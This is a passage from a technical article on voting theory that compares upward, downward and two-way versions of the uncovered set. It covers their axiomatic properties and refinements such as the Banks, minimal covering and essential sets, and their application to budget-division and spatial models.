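Here u and v are any candidates other than x and y. The dots stand for everyone else, in a fixed order on the first ballot and in reverse on the second. Each pair of ballots supports its own arrow and x's win over y. Most other comparisons cancel out, but the ballots for v → x also put v above y, and those for y → v also put x above v. These additions are harmless because x covers y both ways, so v already beats y whenever v beats x, and x already beats v whenever y beats v.

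Judging from the arrows alone, a candidate might therefore be Pareto-dominated exactly when some other candidate covers them both ways. A committee that sees only the pairwise results must exclude all such candidates to be sure of avoiding a Pareto-dominated winner, but it can't exclude anyone else for that reason. In Example B, upward covering excludes b and downward covering excludes c, but no ballots that produce the example's pairwise results would make either one Pareto-dominated, so excluding them needs a different justification.

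The deep set lacks the Pareto guarantee. In Duggan's four-voter example, it keeps b because c ties both a and b, even though everyone prefers a to b. Duggan proves that the guarantee holds under majority rule with an odd number of voters. When the count ignores indifferent voters, c can tie a among an odd number of voters only if at least one voter is indifferent between them. Since everyone prefers a to b, that voter prefers c to b, which is enough to make c beat b.

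A stronger requirement is to exclude y whenever some voter prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, say that Gillies covering meets this requirement, but Duggan gives an example where the upward, downward, two-way and deep sets all fail it. They count votes differently. In Duggan's example, one voter prefers x to y and everyone else is indifferent, so x and y tie under absolute majority rule, but x wins 1–0 under relative majority rule. The inequalities above still hold when some voters are indifferent between x and y, so x covers y both ways.

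### Moving a winner up the ballot

A rule is monotonic if a winner x still wins after some voters move x up their ballots and change nothing else. All three versions have this property. Raising x never worsens x's result against any rival, and it doesn't affect the results between other candidates, so x keeps every direct or two-step route to a rival.

A new ballot with x at the top can still hurt x, because it also affects the results between x's rivals. Suppose that 3 voters rank abc, 2 rank bca and 2 rank cab. Then a beats b 5–2, b beats c 5–2 and c beats a 4–3, so all three candidates are uncovered. If an eighth voter ranks bac, c's win over a becomes a 4–4 tie. The results now match Example B, and upward covering excludes b, the new voter's favourite. Before, b reached a through c, but that route no longer counts because its second step, c against a, must be a win and is now a tie.

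Downward and two-way covering keep b in this election. Holliday and Pacuit, citing Pérez, report that every standard version fails the same test on some ballots.

### Adding and removing candidates

Upward, downward and two-way covering all satisfy amalgamation, also called expansion. A candidate who wins two contests also wins when they are merged, because all of that candidate's routes to rivals remain.

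Under all three versions, the withdrawal of losers never turns another loser into a winner. If y is a loser, some winner x covers y. After the withdrawals, x is still running and still covers y, because removing candidates cannot create an exception to a covering relation.

Withdrawals can cost a winner their place, however. This election has no ties:

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, e |
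| b | c, d, e |
| c | a, d |
| d | a, e |
| e | c |

Since b covers e, the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. Although c beats d, it doesn't cover d, because d beats e and c does not. If we discard e and apply the test again, c covers d, and only a, b and c remain. So the uncovered set can shrink when we apply the test to its own members. Repeating the test until no more candidates drop out gives the iterated uncovered set (Saile and Suksompong, *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, 2018).

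This makes d harder to defend, because the case for keeping d rested on a win over e, whom the committee had already rejected.

Under upward, downward and two-way covering, withdrawing one of several clones never changes whether the group of clones includes a winner, though it can under Fishburn's version.

Voters rank the clones next to one another, so every clone has the same result against any given outsider. If one clone has a route to every outsider, all the clones do. A route through another clone is never necessary, because the first clone could reach the outsider directly. In a contest among the clones alone, at least one is uncovered. Any such clone wins the full election if the clones have routes to all the outsiders, and otherwise no clone wins. As long as one clone remains, withdrawing another doesn't change whether a clone wins.

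The other half of the test is that a clone's withdrawal must not change which outsiders win. An outsider whose route passes through the departing clone can use another clone instead, or reach its target directly if the target is a clone.

### The properties that single out each version

Holliday and Pacuit cite a 1986 theorem of Hervé Moulin that shows how demanding expansion is in elections without ties. If a rule uses only the arrows, treats all candidates alike, elects the majority winner when two candidates run, and satisfies expansion, then it must elect every uncovered candidate and may also elect others.

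To prove this, let x be uncovered and take any other candidate y. If x beats y, then x wins a contest between the two. If y beats x, then x beats some z who beats y, so the three form a cycle. A rule that treats candidates alike and depends only on who beats whom must elect all three members of a cycle, so x wins the contest among them. Together these contests include every candidate, so by expansion x wins the whole election.

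With ties, x may only tie z, and then the three candidates do not form a balanced cycle. Brandt and Dong replace equal treatment with other conditions. They consider all rules that elect the majority winner between two candidates, or both if they tie. Among these, they prove that the Gillies set is the finest, meaning that it always gives the smallest set of winners, with two properties:

- **Quasi-transitive local rationalisability.** The rule works by elimination, and everyone whom nobody eliminates wins. If x eliminates y and y eliminates z, then x eliminates z. If x eliminates y, it still does so after other candidates withdraw.
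- **Weak idempotency.** If the rule elects exactly two candidates, it elects both again when only those two run. In other words, the two must tie.

The first property holds exactly when expansion holds and withdrawing losers never creates new winners. Brandt and Dong credit this result to Tyson (2008).

The proof again builds the election from small contests. Suppose that x is in the Gillies set but y beats x. Then x beats or ties some z who beats y. If a rule with the two properties did not elect x from these three candidates, there would be three possibilities:

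1. Only y wins. Then y eliminates z, and would still do so with x gone. But z beats y.
2. Only z wins. Then z eliminates x, and would still do so with y gone. But x beats or ties z.
3. Both y and z win. Then they must tie. But z beats y.

Each is impossible, so x wins the small contest. Expansion again extends the result to the whole election.

The other versions have similar descriptions, which use the condition that, in three-candidate elections, anyone who beats a winner must also win. Brandt and Dong find that the downward set is the finest rule that satisfies this condition and the first property above. Citing Peris and Subiza (1999), they add that the two-way set is the finest rule that satisfies all three conditions. Dutta and Laslier also characterised the two-way set in 1999.

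Example B, where a beats b, b beats c, and a ties c, separates the versions:

| Version | Winners in Example B | Two sole winners always tie | With three candidates, anyone who beats a winner also wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | {a, c} | Yes | No |
| Downward | {a, b} | No | Yes |
| Two-way | {a, b, c} | Yes | Yes |

Upward covering fails the last condition because b beats the winner c. Downward covering fails the other condition because its two winners, a and b, do not tie.

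Upward covering also gives a guarantee about Duggan's stable shortlists, where every outsider loses to at least one member. The Gillies set contains every member of such a shortlist who loses to no other member. If the members all tie one another, the Gillies set therefore contains the whole shortlist, which in that case game theorists call a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set.

In the six-candidate example where the upward and downward sets share no members, {a, c, e} is a list of this kind. Its members tie one another, while a beats b, c beats d and e beats f. The upward set is exactly {a, c, e}, so the downward set contains none of the three. The two-way set always includes such a list because it contains the upward set.

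### Strategic voting

None of the versions removes the incentive to vote strategically. Suppose five voters sincerely rank abc, abc, cab, bac and bac. Candidate a beats b 3–2 and c 4–1, so a is the Condorcet winner. If the two bac voters report bca instead, c beats a 3–2. Candidate a still beats b and b still beats c, so all three candidates are now uncovered.

If a random draw settles the result, the two voters have given up a certain win for their second choice, a, in exchange for a one-in-three chance of each candidate winning. This is worthwhile for a voter who likes b much more than a, and a only slightly more than c. Holliday and Pacuit note that, by well-known theorems, every reasonable voting method sometimes rewards strategic voting.

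A positive result is possible under weaker assumptions about how voters compare sets of winners. Under a cautious standard that Jerry Kelly used in 1977, a voter prefers a different set Y to X only if every member of Y is at least as good for that voter as every member of X. The two voters above do not gain by this standard, because c might win and they prefer a to c.

If voters have strict preferences, no group can use false ballots to obtain a two-way set that every member of the group considers better in this sense. The proof uses the contest in which two parties each nominate a candidate at random:

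1. Let X be the two-way set on sincere ballots and Y the two-way set after the group misreports. Suppose that every member of the group considers Y better than X. Since preferences are strict, X and Y have at most one candidate in common.
2. Let p be an equilibrium lottery on the sincere results, and q one on the reported results. We can choose each to include every candidate who appears in any equilibrium. A standard theorem on such games then lets us choose them so that each lottery wins on average against every candidate it leaves out. By Dutta and Laslier's theorem, p draws only from X and q only from Y.
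3. On the sincere results, p at least draws with q on average. On the reported results, q at least draws with p. But members of the group already ranked the candidates in Y above those in X, so misreporting can only have helped p against q. Both comparisons must therefore be exact draws.
4. Since p would win on average against anyone it leaves out, q can include only candidates whom p includes. The reverse is also true, so the lotteries include the same candidates, who belong to both X and Y. There is only one such candidate. That candidate beats everyone else on both sets of ballots, so X and Y are the same and the group has gained nothing.

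The argument doesn't extend to the upward and downward sets when pairs tie, because those sets can leave out every equilibrium candidate. It also doesn't protect against voters who are willing to gamble, like the two in the example.

### Covering as a collective ranking

Holliday and Kelley use Gillies covering to rank candidates as well as to pick winners. They rank x above y if x covers y, and rank two candidates equally if they have the same wins and the same losses. All other pairs are left uncompared. In Example B, a ranks above b, and c is not comparable with either.

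Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow required the collective ranking to be transitive and complete, so that it compares every pair, and to place x above y whenever every voter does. He also required that the collective order of x and y depend only on how each voter ranks those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more candidates, only dictatorships meet all these conditions, and in a dictatorship the collective ranking always follows one voter's strict preferences.

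The Gillies ranking is transitive, respects unanimous preferences and gives no voter a veto. It gives up completeness and independence. Holliday and Kelley argue against independence with two elections:

| Election | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | abc | bac | abc |
| Second | abc | bca | cab |

Each voter ranks a and b the same way in both elections. In the first, a beats both rivals, so it is reasonable to rank a above b. Independence would then require a above b in the second election too. But the second election is a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike would also have to rank b above c and c above a, making the ranking circular.

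Holliday and Kelley conclude that a has the same advantage over b in both elections, but the standard it must exceed differs. For Gillies covering, the advantage is a's margin over b. The standard is 0 if every third candidate who beats a also beats b, and otherwise it is the total number of voters. The margin is 1 in both elections, which exceeds the standard of 0 in the first but not the standard of 3 in the second, where c beats a but loses to b.

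A defender of independence could refuse to rank a above b even in the first election, for example by requiring a supermajority. To rule out cycles among m candidates, the winner of a pair needs support from more than (m − 1)/m of the voters who take a side. That is two-thirds for three candidates and 90% for ten, so the rule would leave most pairs in a large field unranked. The defender could also accept circular rankings, but then there may be no top candidate. The argument against independence is therefore strong for anyone who wants to avoid cycles and let majorities decide ordinary cases.

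Without independence, voters can change the collective ranking of a and b without changing their own order of the two. In the five-voter example, the two bac voters removed a's place above b by moving c above a.

The Gillies ranking offers weaker protection. If two sets of ballots agree on a and b, they cannot produce opposite rankings of the two, because one alternative must beat another to rank above it. The two voters could stop a from ranking above b, but they could not make b rank above a.

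Weakening independence in this way is not enough if the ranking must still be complete. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem of Baigent (1987), which they state for at least four candidates. It says that if a complete and transitive ranking respects unanimity and this weaker form of independence, there is a voter whose strict preferences it can never reverse.

Arrow defended completeness by arguing that society must always make some choice. Holliday and Kelley reply that a committee can choose the candidates with nobody ranked above them, which doesn't require comparing every pair.

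The ranking also lets a committee work in stages if it calculates covering once, for the full field. In Example B, suppose that b and c meet in the first round and a joins in the second. Neither b nor c ranks above the other, so both advance. In the second round, a eliminates b, leaving {a, c}, the same result as in a single round. If the committee recalculated covering in each round, b would eliminate c in the first, a would eliminate b in the second, and only a would remain.

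The weakest part of the proposal is its standard, which is either zero or the size of the electorate. Suppose a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. The Gillies ranking places none of the three above another, however small c's win over a is. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts the largest wins first and ignores any that would complete a cycle. It places a above b and b above c, and Holliday and Kelley show that it also fits their model of advantages and standards.

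## Narrowing the uncovered set to fewer winners

A committee can defend electing any candidate in the uncovered set, but the set may contain several candidates for one seat. Its size depends on how many candidates run and how evenly matched they are.

### How large the set tends to be

Suppose that a coin toss decides every pair among m candidates. For y to cover x, y must beat x, and none of the other m − 2 candidates may give x a two-step route to y. Each of them fails to provide one with probability 3/4. The expected number of covering pairs is therefore

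m(m − 1) × ½ × (3/4)^(m−2).

This is about 4.5 for ten candidates but 0.0012 for fifty. With fifty candidates, the uncovered set contains all of them more than 99.8% of the time.

Saile and Suksompong proved that the uncovered set also tends to contain everyone in large fields when the contests are lopsided. In their model, each pair has its own odds, the results are independent, and every candidate beats any other with probability at least p. If p is at least c√(ln m/m) for some constant c above √2, the probability that the uncovered set contains everyone tends to 1 as m, the number of candidates, grows. The square root appears because a third candidate gives x a route to y (x beats the third candidate, who beats y) with probability at least p². The expected number of routes, about p²m, must exceed 2 ln m for all of the roughly m² ordered pairs to have one.

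The threshold is tight up to a constant factor. If the m candidates are ordered by strength and each upset has probability at most 0.6√(ln m/m), the uncovered set almost surely leaves someone out. For 1,000 candidates, this bound is about 5%, and the earlier threshold is about 12%. The Smith set includes everyone even when upsets are much rarer, as long as their probability p is large compared with 1/m.

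These theorems have little bearing on ordinary elections because they assume that the result of each pairwise comparison is independent of the others, whereas a voter who ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c. In *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and Seedig (2016) tested eleven rules on simulated voters and real data, and found that most of the rules excluded many more candidates than the theorems suggest. Nearly all the public elections surveyed earlier had a Condorcet winner, who was therefore the only member of the uncovered set.

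### Uncovered ways of assigning houses

In February 2026, Brandt and colleagues measured the three versions of the set in a setting where ties are common. The alternatives are the ways to assign n houses to n people, one each, so there are 120 assignments for five people and 5,040 for seven.

| | Five people | Seven people |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences examined | all 9,078,630 cases, ignoring relabelling | 1,000 random cases |
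| Most common size, two-way set | 2 | 2 |
| Most common size, downward set | 2 | 2 |
| Most common size, upward set | 2 | 4 |

The upward (Gillies) set was the smallest on average, and the downward (Bordes) set was almost indistinguishable from the two-way (McKelvey) set. With seven people, the most common size of the upward set was larger than that of the other two. Its average could still be smaller if the other two were large more often.

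Brandt and colleagues attribute the upward set's advantage to the many small cases that have an undominated assignment, which upward covers every assignment it beats. The advantage may therefore shrink where undominated alternatives are rare.

All three sets were far smaller than the Smith set, which always has 1, 2, 118, 119 or 120 members when there are five people. These results differ greatly from the random tournaments in which no alternative is eliminated, because the preferences of a few people determine all the comparisons between assignments.

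### Four smaller sets

Scott and Fey (2012), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, describe "smaller is better" as a central principle in the search for new winning conditions. But electing the first uncovered candidate in alphabetical order would also give a small set, so each further exclusion needs its own reason.

Example A (ballots abcd, dabc and bcda) has the uncovered set {a, b, d}. Example C is a six-candidate election without ties, in which the methods differ more:

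| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | b, d, e |
| b | c, e, f |
| c | a, d, f |
| d | b, f |
| e | c, d |
| f | a, e |

Everyone in Example C is uncovered. The methods explained below give these results:

| Method | Example A | Example C |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set | {a, b, d} | everyone |
| Repeated elimination | {a, b, d} | everyone |
| Banks set | {a, b, d} | everyone |
| Minimal covering set | {a, b, d} | {a, b, c} |
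| Essential set | {a, b, d} | {a, b, c} |
| Hardest to dislodge | {a, b, d} | {a, b, c} |
| Most wins | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |

#### Repeated elimination

The simplest method is to keep repeating the covering test on the survivors, which gives the iterated uncovered set. Repeating the test doesn't narrow the set in Example A, where the three survivors form a cycle, or in Example C, where nobody drops out in the first round. Brandt and Fischer note that the resulting set fails some conditions that theorists consider essential.

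#### The minimal covering set

Bhaskar Dutta proposed a stricter test in 1988. A covering set is a shortlist with two properties:

- no member covers another when only the members run;
- if any one outsider joins the members, some member covers that outsider.

A minimal covering set is one that contains no smaller covering set. Dutta proved that a tournament has exactly one.

In Example C it is {a, b, c}. These three form a cycle, so none covers another. If d is added to these three, it beats only b, while a beats both b and d, so a covers d. Likewise, b covers e if e is added, and c covers f if f is added.

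In the full field, a fails to cover d only because of f, who beats a. Similarly, c fails to cover f only because of e, and b fails to cover e only because of d. Each of the three outsiders therefore needs another outsider to stay uncovered, and would be covered if compared with the shortlist alone. Repeated elimination cannot remove them because there is no first candidate to remove.

#### The essential set

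Suppose two parties each nominate a candidate. The essential set contains every candidate whom a party might nominate in some equilibrium of this game. In Example C, each party nominates a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. Against this lottery, d, e and f each win one time in three and lose two times in three.

A computer can find the set by linear programming. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if i beats j, −1 if j beats i and 0 if they tie, and let sⱼ be the probability of choosing j. The program looks for non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 and make ε as large as possible, subject to two conditions for every candidate i:

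- Σⱼ Mᵢⱼsⱼ ≤ 0;
- sᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼsⱼ ≥ ε.

The first condition means that no candidate does better than even against the lottery. When ε is above zero, the second means that any candidate with zero probability in the lottery does worse than even against it. The candidates with positive probability then form the essential set.

For two-way covering, the essential set is contained in the minimal covering set, which is contained in the set that repeated elimination leaves. The essential set can be much smaller than the other two. In a random tournament it contains half of the candidates on average, while the minimal covering set and the uncovered set almost always contain every candidate when there are many.

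#### The Banks set

Jeffrey Banks defined the Banks set in 1985 using chains of candidates, in which each candidate beats all those further down. The candidate at the top of a chain belongs to the set if no candidate outside the chain beats all its members.

In Example A, a tops the chain a, b, c, which d cannot extend because d beats a but not b. Candidate b tops b, c, d, and d tops d, a. Candidate c can top only c alone or the chain c, d, and b beats everyone in both, so c is not in the Banks set. In Example C, d tops the chain d, b, f, so d is in the Banks set even though it is not in the minimal covering set.

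Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. A chain can start with any candidate and grow by repeatedly adding someone who beats everyone already in it. When no such person exists, the last candidate added is a member. Deciding whether a particular candidate belongs to the set is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a committee filled a seat by building one chain, the result could depend on which candidate it started with. In Example A, starting from a elects d, while starting from b elects a.

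#### Why none of the four can fill a single seat

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, each of these sets has at least three members. In each set, a member who loses to anybody also loses to another member. In the minimal covering set, for example, if an outsider v beats a member x, some member covers v when v is added to the set, so that member also beats x. Since every candidate loses to somebody, every member loses to another member, and following these losses leads to a cycle of at least three members, as with the uncovered set.

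The four sets can shorten the list, but choosing one person takes further information, such as the number of wins, the size of the wins or the outcome of a draw.

### Counting wins and measuring them

#### The candidate who is hardest to dislodge

Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021), in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, studied a general way to refine any set of winners. A winner's margin of victory is the smallest number of pairwise results that must change to remove that winner from the set. Despite its name, it need not involve vote counts.

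We can read a candidate's margin of victory for the uncovered set from W + W², the matrix used in the tournament test. Each entry counts the routes of one or two wins from one candidate to another. Reversing one result blocks one route and never creates a new one, so the margin is the smallest number in the candidate's row, leaving out the diagonal. In Example C, a, b and c each have exactly two routes to every rival, so their margins are 2. Candidate d has only one route to a, so a single reversal would let a cover d. The margins of d, e and f are 1.

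In Example A, the three uncovered candidates each have a margin of 1. If b had beaten a, for instance, b would be the Condorcet winner and cover everyone else.

#### The most wins

The Copeland score, named after A. H. Copeland, is a candidate's number of wins, usually with half a point for each tie. In Example A, a and b score 2 and d scores 1, so the score reduces the uncovered set to {a, b}.

That result depends on c. If the committee counts only wins among the three survivors, each has one win and all three tie. The rules should therefore state whether the score counts wins against all candidates or only against survivors. Counting all wins gives a and b credit for beating c, whom the committee has already rejected, but counting only wins among survivors often leaves them tied in a cycle.

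With upward covering, ties can make the winner depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, d and e, and all other pairs tie. Candidate b has the highest score, with 3 points to a's 2.5. But a covers b upward, because a beats b and nobody beats a. A committee that prefers the upward version must apply the covering test first and then compare scores from the full field, which elects a. With two-way covering, the order doesn't affect the winner, because a candidate who covers another both ways has more wins and fewer losses.

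#### The smallest loss

Holliday's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If several candidates have the most wins, the one with the smallest loss is elected. He designed the rule for "Final Four" elections, in which four candidates advance from an earlier round, as in Alaska. If no head-to-head comparison is tied, the winner is always uncovered, because any candidate with the most wins is uncovered.

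Four candidates have six contests, and so six losses, between them, which means at least one candidate loses no more than once. Each candidate with the most wins therefore has at most one loss to compare. With five candidates, everyone can lose twice, so the leaders may have more than one loss each. Holliday's 2025 "Final Five" version compares the leaders' smallest losses, because reversing that one result would put a leader ahead on wins alone. An earlier version compared their worst losses.

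In Example A, a and b lead with two wins each, and each has lost once by 2–1. They tie under the rule, so Holliday would use a random draw. He also considered a variant that elects the leader who beats all the other leaders, which would elect a.

He objects that an unrelated contest can change the winner under the variant. Suppose a larger electorate produces the same arrows as Example A, with b losing to a by 10 votes, d losing to b by 20 and a losing to d by 30. The main rule elects b, who has the smallest loss, while the variant elects a. If d now beats c instead of losing to c, then a, b and d each have two wins and none of them beats both of the others. The variant then falls back on the smallest loss and elects b, although no result involving a or b has changed. The main rule still elects b.

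A supporter of a can still complain that a majority preferred a to b. In a cycle, every possible winner faces such a complaint. The main rule chooses the leader with the smallest majority against them.

#### Covering with margins

The covering test can also use margins. In one version, x covers y if x beats y and, for every other candidate z, x's margin over z is at least as large as y's. The candidates whom nobody covers in this sense form a weighted uncovered set.

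This version's condition for covering is harder to meet, so it excludes fewer candidates than the ordinary uncovered set does. In Example A, b still covers c, because both lose to a by one vote and both beat d by one vote. If c had beaten d by more votes than b did, c would have stayed in the set. The weighted set suits a committee that worries about excluding people on thin margins. The earlier proof for ordinary covering compared margins, so it also shows that the weighted set removes every Pareto-dominated candidate.

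The weighted version is also harder to explain to voters. Contet and colleagues found that computing the shortest proof that a candidate belongs to a weighted uncovered set is NP-complete, but a computer can quickly find the shortest proofs for the ordinary set. With ten candidates and 101 voters, the shortest proof for the weighted set can require between 109 and 918 individual votes on pairs.

#### Drawing lots

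A draw can give the remaining candidates equal chances or use the probabilities from the essential set. The second has the advantage that no candidate beats it on average in majority comparisons. In Examples A and C, the two draws are the same once the committee has cut the list to the essential set. The committee should choose the draw before the votes come in.

### Where upward covering behaves differently

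With ties, each of the three versions of covering has its own minimal covering sets. Only the two-way version keeps Dutta's guarantee that there is exactly one.

Under downward covering, there may be no shortlist that meets both conditions. Example B, where a beats b, b beats c and a ties c, has none. The shortlist {a, c} fails because neither a nor c covers b downward when b is added, and every other shortlist also fails one of the conditions.

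There is always at least one minimal upward covering set, but there may be several. In the four-voter cycle that left the shallow set empty, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while the other two pairs tie. The set {a, c} is a minimal upward covering set. If b is added, a covers it, because a beats b and no candidate in the enlarged set beats a. If d is added instead, c covers it for the same reason. By symmetry, {b, d} is also a minimal upward covering set. No rule that uses only the majority comparisons and treats the candidates alike can select one pair over the other, and the union of the two pairs contains all four candidates.

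#### Stable sets

Both pairs are also von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets, shortlists whose members all tie while every outsider loses to some member. Brandt and Fischer proved that every stable set is a minimal upward covering set:

1. The members tie, so none covers another.
2. Any outsider x loses to some member y. Nobody on the list beats y, so y covers x when x joins.
3. If we remove a member s, nobody left on the list beats s, so nobody covers s when s returns. No smaller part of the list is therefore a covering set.

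A stable set, an old idea from game theory, does not always exist. For example, there is none when three candidates beat one another in a cycle. A minimal upward covering set always exists, so it extends the idea to such elections.

#### The cost of computing them

Brandt and Fischer found a fast method for computing the two-way minimal covering set. It starts with the essential set as a shortlist and tests each outsider by adding it to the shortlist alone, noting those that no member covers. It then finds the essential set among the outsiders it noted, adds its members to the shortlist, and repeats until there is nobody left to add.

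For upward covering, they proved that deciding whether a candidate belongs to some minimal covering set is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. Each true-or-false variable becomes a four-candidate cycle like the one above, in which one pair stands for "true" and the other for "false". Other candidates represent the puzzle's conditions. One marked candidate belongs to a minimal upward covering set exactly when some combination of choices satisfies every condition.

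*The Complexity of Computing Minimal Unidirectional Covering Sets* strengthened this result by showing that, unless P = NP, no fast general method can find even one minimal upward covering set, although such a set always exists. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

#### An election where the upward set misses the essential set

Duggan's ten-candidate example shows how far upward covering can depart from the equilibrium candidates. Candidates 1 to 5 stand in a circle, and each beats the next two. Each also has a challenger, a for 1, b for 2, and so on to e for 5. A challenger beats its own numbered candidate, loses to the two numbered candidates who beat that candidate, and ties everyone else.

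| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Each of a to e | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Candidate a covers 1 upward, because a beats 1 and the only candidates who beat a, 4 and 5, also beat 1. Each of the other challengers covers a different numbered candidate in the same way, so the upward uncovered set is {a, b, c, d, e}. But if a party picks one of the numbered candidates at random, a challenger beats one of the five and loses to two. The essential set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which has no member in common with the upward uncovered set.

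The two-way minimal covering set contains all ten candidates. The fast method starts with 1 to 5. None of them covers any challenger both ways, so the method adds the challengers, who all tie.

Duggan also proved that the upward uncovered set always shares a member with the two-way minimal covering set. Let Y be that covering set, and let x be a member of Y whom no other member covers upward when only Y's members run. Suppose some y covers x upward in the full election. Then y is outside Y, so some z in Y covers y both ways when y joins. Since z beats y, z also beats x. Any member of Y who beats z beats y, and therefore x. So z covers x upward within Y, which contradicts the choice of x.

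This guarantee does not hold for minimal upward covering sets. Brandt and Fischer give an example in which a minimal upward covering set shares no member with the two-way minimal covering set.

### Is two-way covering better for narrowing?

These results explain much of the appeal of two-way covering. A committee can start with the two-way uncovered set and move to smaller sets, each inside the last, without having to choose between rival shortlists. Each set is quick to compute and keeps all the equilibrium candidates. Under upward covering, the same process can leave the committee to choose between {a, c} and {b, d}, or lose the equilibrium candidates at the first step.

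A defender of upward covering can reply that most of these problems concern its minimal covering sets. The upward uncovered set is unique and quick to compute, and so is the set that remains after repeated elimination. A committee can stop there and choose among the remaining candidates by scores or a draw. In the four-candidate cycle, the two-way version avoids choosing between the pairs only because it keeps all four candidates.

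The computing problem also has little bearing on most elections. Ten candidates have only 1,023 possible shortlists, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. The difficulty matters for problems with very many alternatives, such as assigning houses.

Duggan's example is harder to answer, because upward covering rejects the five candidates with the better records. The defender can point out that {a, b, c, d, e} is a stable set, meaning that no majority prefers one challenger to another and each numbered candidate loses to at least one challenger. Electing 1 would mean passing over a, whom a majority prefers to 1 and who loses only to candidates who also beat 1. That is a good answer for a committee that mainly wants to avoid defeats, but it won't satisfy a committee that wants its winner to beat more than one opponent.

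## Applying the conditions to a continuum of policies

Committees and legislatures often choose among infinitely many policies, such as tax rates or divisions of a budget. The definitions of covering stay the same, with policies in place of candidates. But nobody can list every comparison, and a search that moves from each covered policy to one that covers it may never end.

### Why undominated policies are rare

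In the simplest spatial models, voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal point. When the policies lie on a line, the median voter's ideal point is undominated. In two dimensions there is usually no undominated policy.

Suppose three voters have ideal points A, B and C, which form a triangle. Any policy off the line through A and B loses to the nearest point on that line, because that point is closer to both A and B. The same holds for the lines through the other two pairs. No policy lies on all three lines, so every policy loses to some other policy.

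In 1967 Charles Plott worked out how much symmetry an undominated policy requires. With an odd number of voters, it must normally be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must pair off so that the voters in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one voter's preferences usually destroys this balance. The balance is less fragile with an even number of voters. If four ideal points are the corners of a convex four-sided figure, the point where the diagonals cross is undominated, because any move away from it brings at most two voters closer.

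Without an undominated policy, a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. Three players dividing 100 cents, each wanting as much as possible, might vote as follows:

1. (40, 30, 30) loses to (50, 50, 0), which players 1 and 2 prefer.
2. (50, 50, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), which players 1 and 3 prefer.
3. (60, 0, 40) loses to (0, 10, 90), which players 2 and 3 prefer.

Players 1 and 2 each supported two of the three changes, and both ended up with less than they started with. The "chaos theorems" that McKelvey and Norman Schofield published in the 1970s show that such chains can usually connect any two policies, in which case the Smith set excludes almost nothing.

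The uncovered set gave political scientists a narrower prediction. If y covers x, legislators who look ahead have little reason to propose x, since y beats it and does at least as well against other proposals. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2003), in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, describe the aim as finding limits on the outcome that hold under many institutions.

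### Dividing a dollar

When players divide a dollar by majority vote, the prediction depends on the definition of covering. The Pareto set consists of the policies that no other policy improves on for everyone; here, those are the divisions that hand out the whole dollar. Elizabeth Penn compared three versions of covering in *Alternate definitions of the uncovered set and their implications* (2006). According to Miller, she found that the upward (Gillies) and two-way (McKelvey) uncovered sets both equal the Pareto set, while the downward uncovered set contains only the Pareto divisions that give something to more than half of the players.

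With three players and the whole dollar spent, one division beats another exactly when two players get more from it.

#### Upward and two-way covering exclude nothing

Suppose y beats x by giving more to players 1 and 2 and less to player 3. To show that y does not cover x upward, we need a division z that beats y but not x.

We can construct a division z from y by cutting player 2's share back to what x gives that player. A little of this money goes to player 3, who still gets less than under x, and the rest goes to player 1. Players 1 and 3 prefer z to y, so z beats y. Compared with x, player 1 gains, player 3 loses and player 2 gets the same, so z ties x.

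For example, (30, 30, 40) beats (0, 0, 100) but doesn't cover it upward, because (50, 0, 50) beats (30, 30, 40) and only ties (0, 0, 100). The same construction works for any x and y after renumbering the players, so every division is in the upward set. The two-way set always contains the upward set, so it includes every division too.

#### Downward covering excludes the winner-take-all divisions

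The division (0, 0, 100) beats nothing, because only player 3 could prefer it to another division. Anything that beats it therefore covers it downward. This rules out the three divisions that give one player everything.

All the others survive. Suppose x pays at least two players and y beats x. One player, k, gets less under y than under x, so x pays k something. It also pays at least one other player, i. Let z give k the same amount as y does, give i nothing, and give the rest to the third player, j. Then i and k both prefer x to z, so x beats z. But y only ties z, because i prefers y, j prefers z and k is indifferent. So y does not cover x downward.

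With x = (60, 40, 0) and y = (70, 10, 20), for instance, z is (0, 10, 90).

Excluding three points makes little difference, but the difference between the definitions grows with the number of players. In a legislature of 101 members, downward covering predicts that at least 51 will get something, while upward and two-way covering allow one member to take the whole budget.

#### Does the set predict anything?

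In *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, Epstein (1997) found that nearly the whole Pareto set is uncovered when politicians care only about their own district's share. Epstein concluded that predicting who benefits requires a model of the institutions the group uses to decide.

That objection is strong for purely distributive politics, but Dutta and colleagues show that the set can be more informative when voters also value other people's projects. Suppose that three voters divide a budget among three projects, and each voter i values a dollar spent on their favourite, project i, at 1. Voters 1 and 2 value a dollar spent on each other's project at v, and voter 3 values a dollar spent on project 1 at w, where v and w are between 0 and 1. No voter values any other spending.

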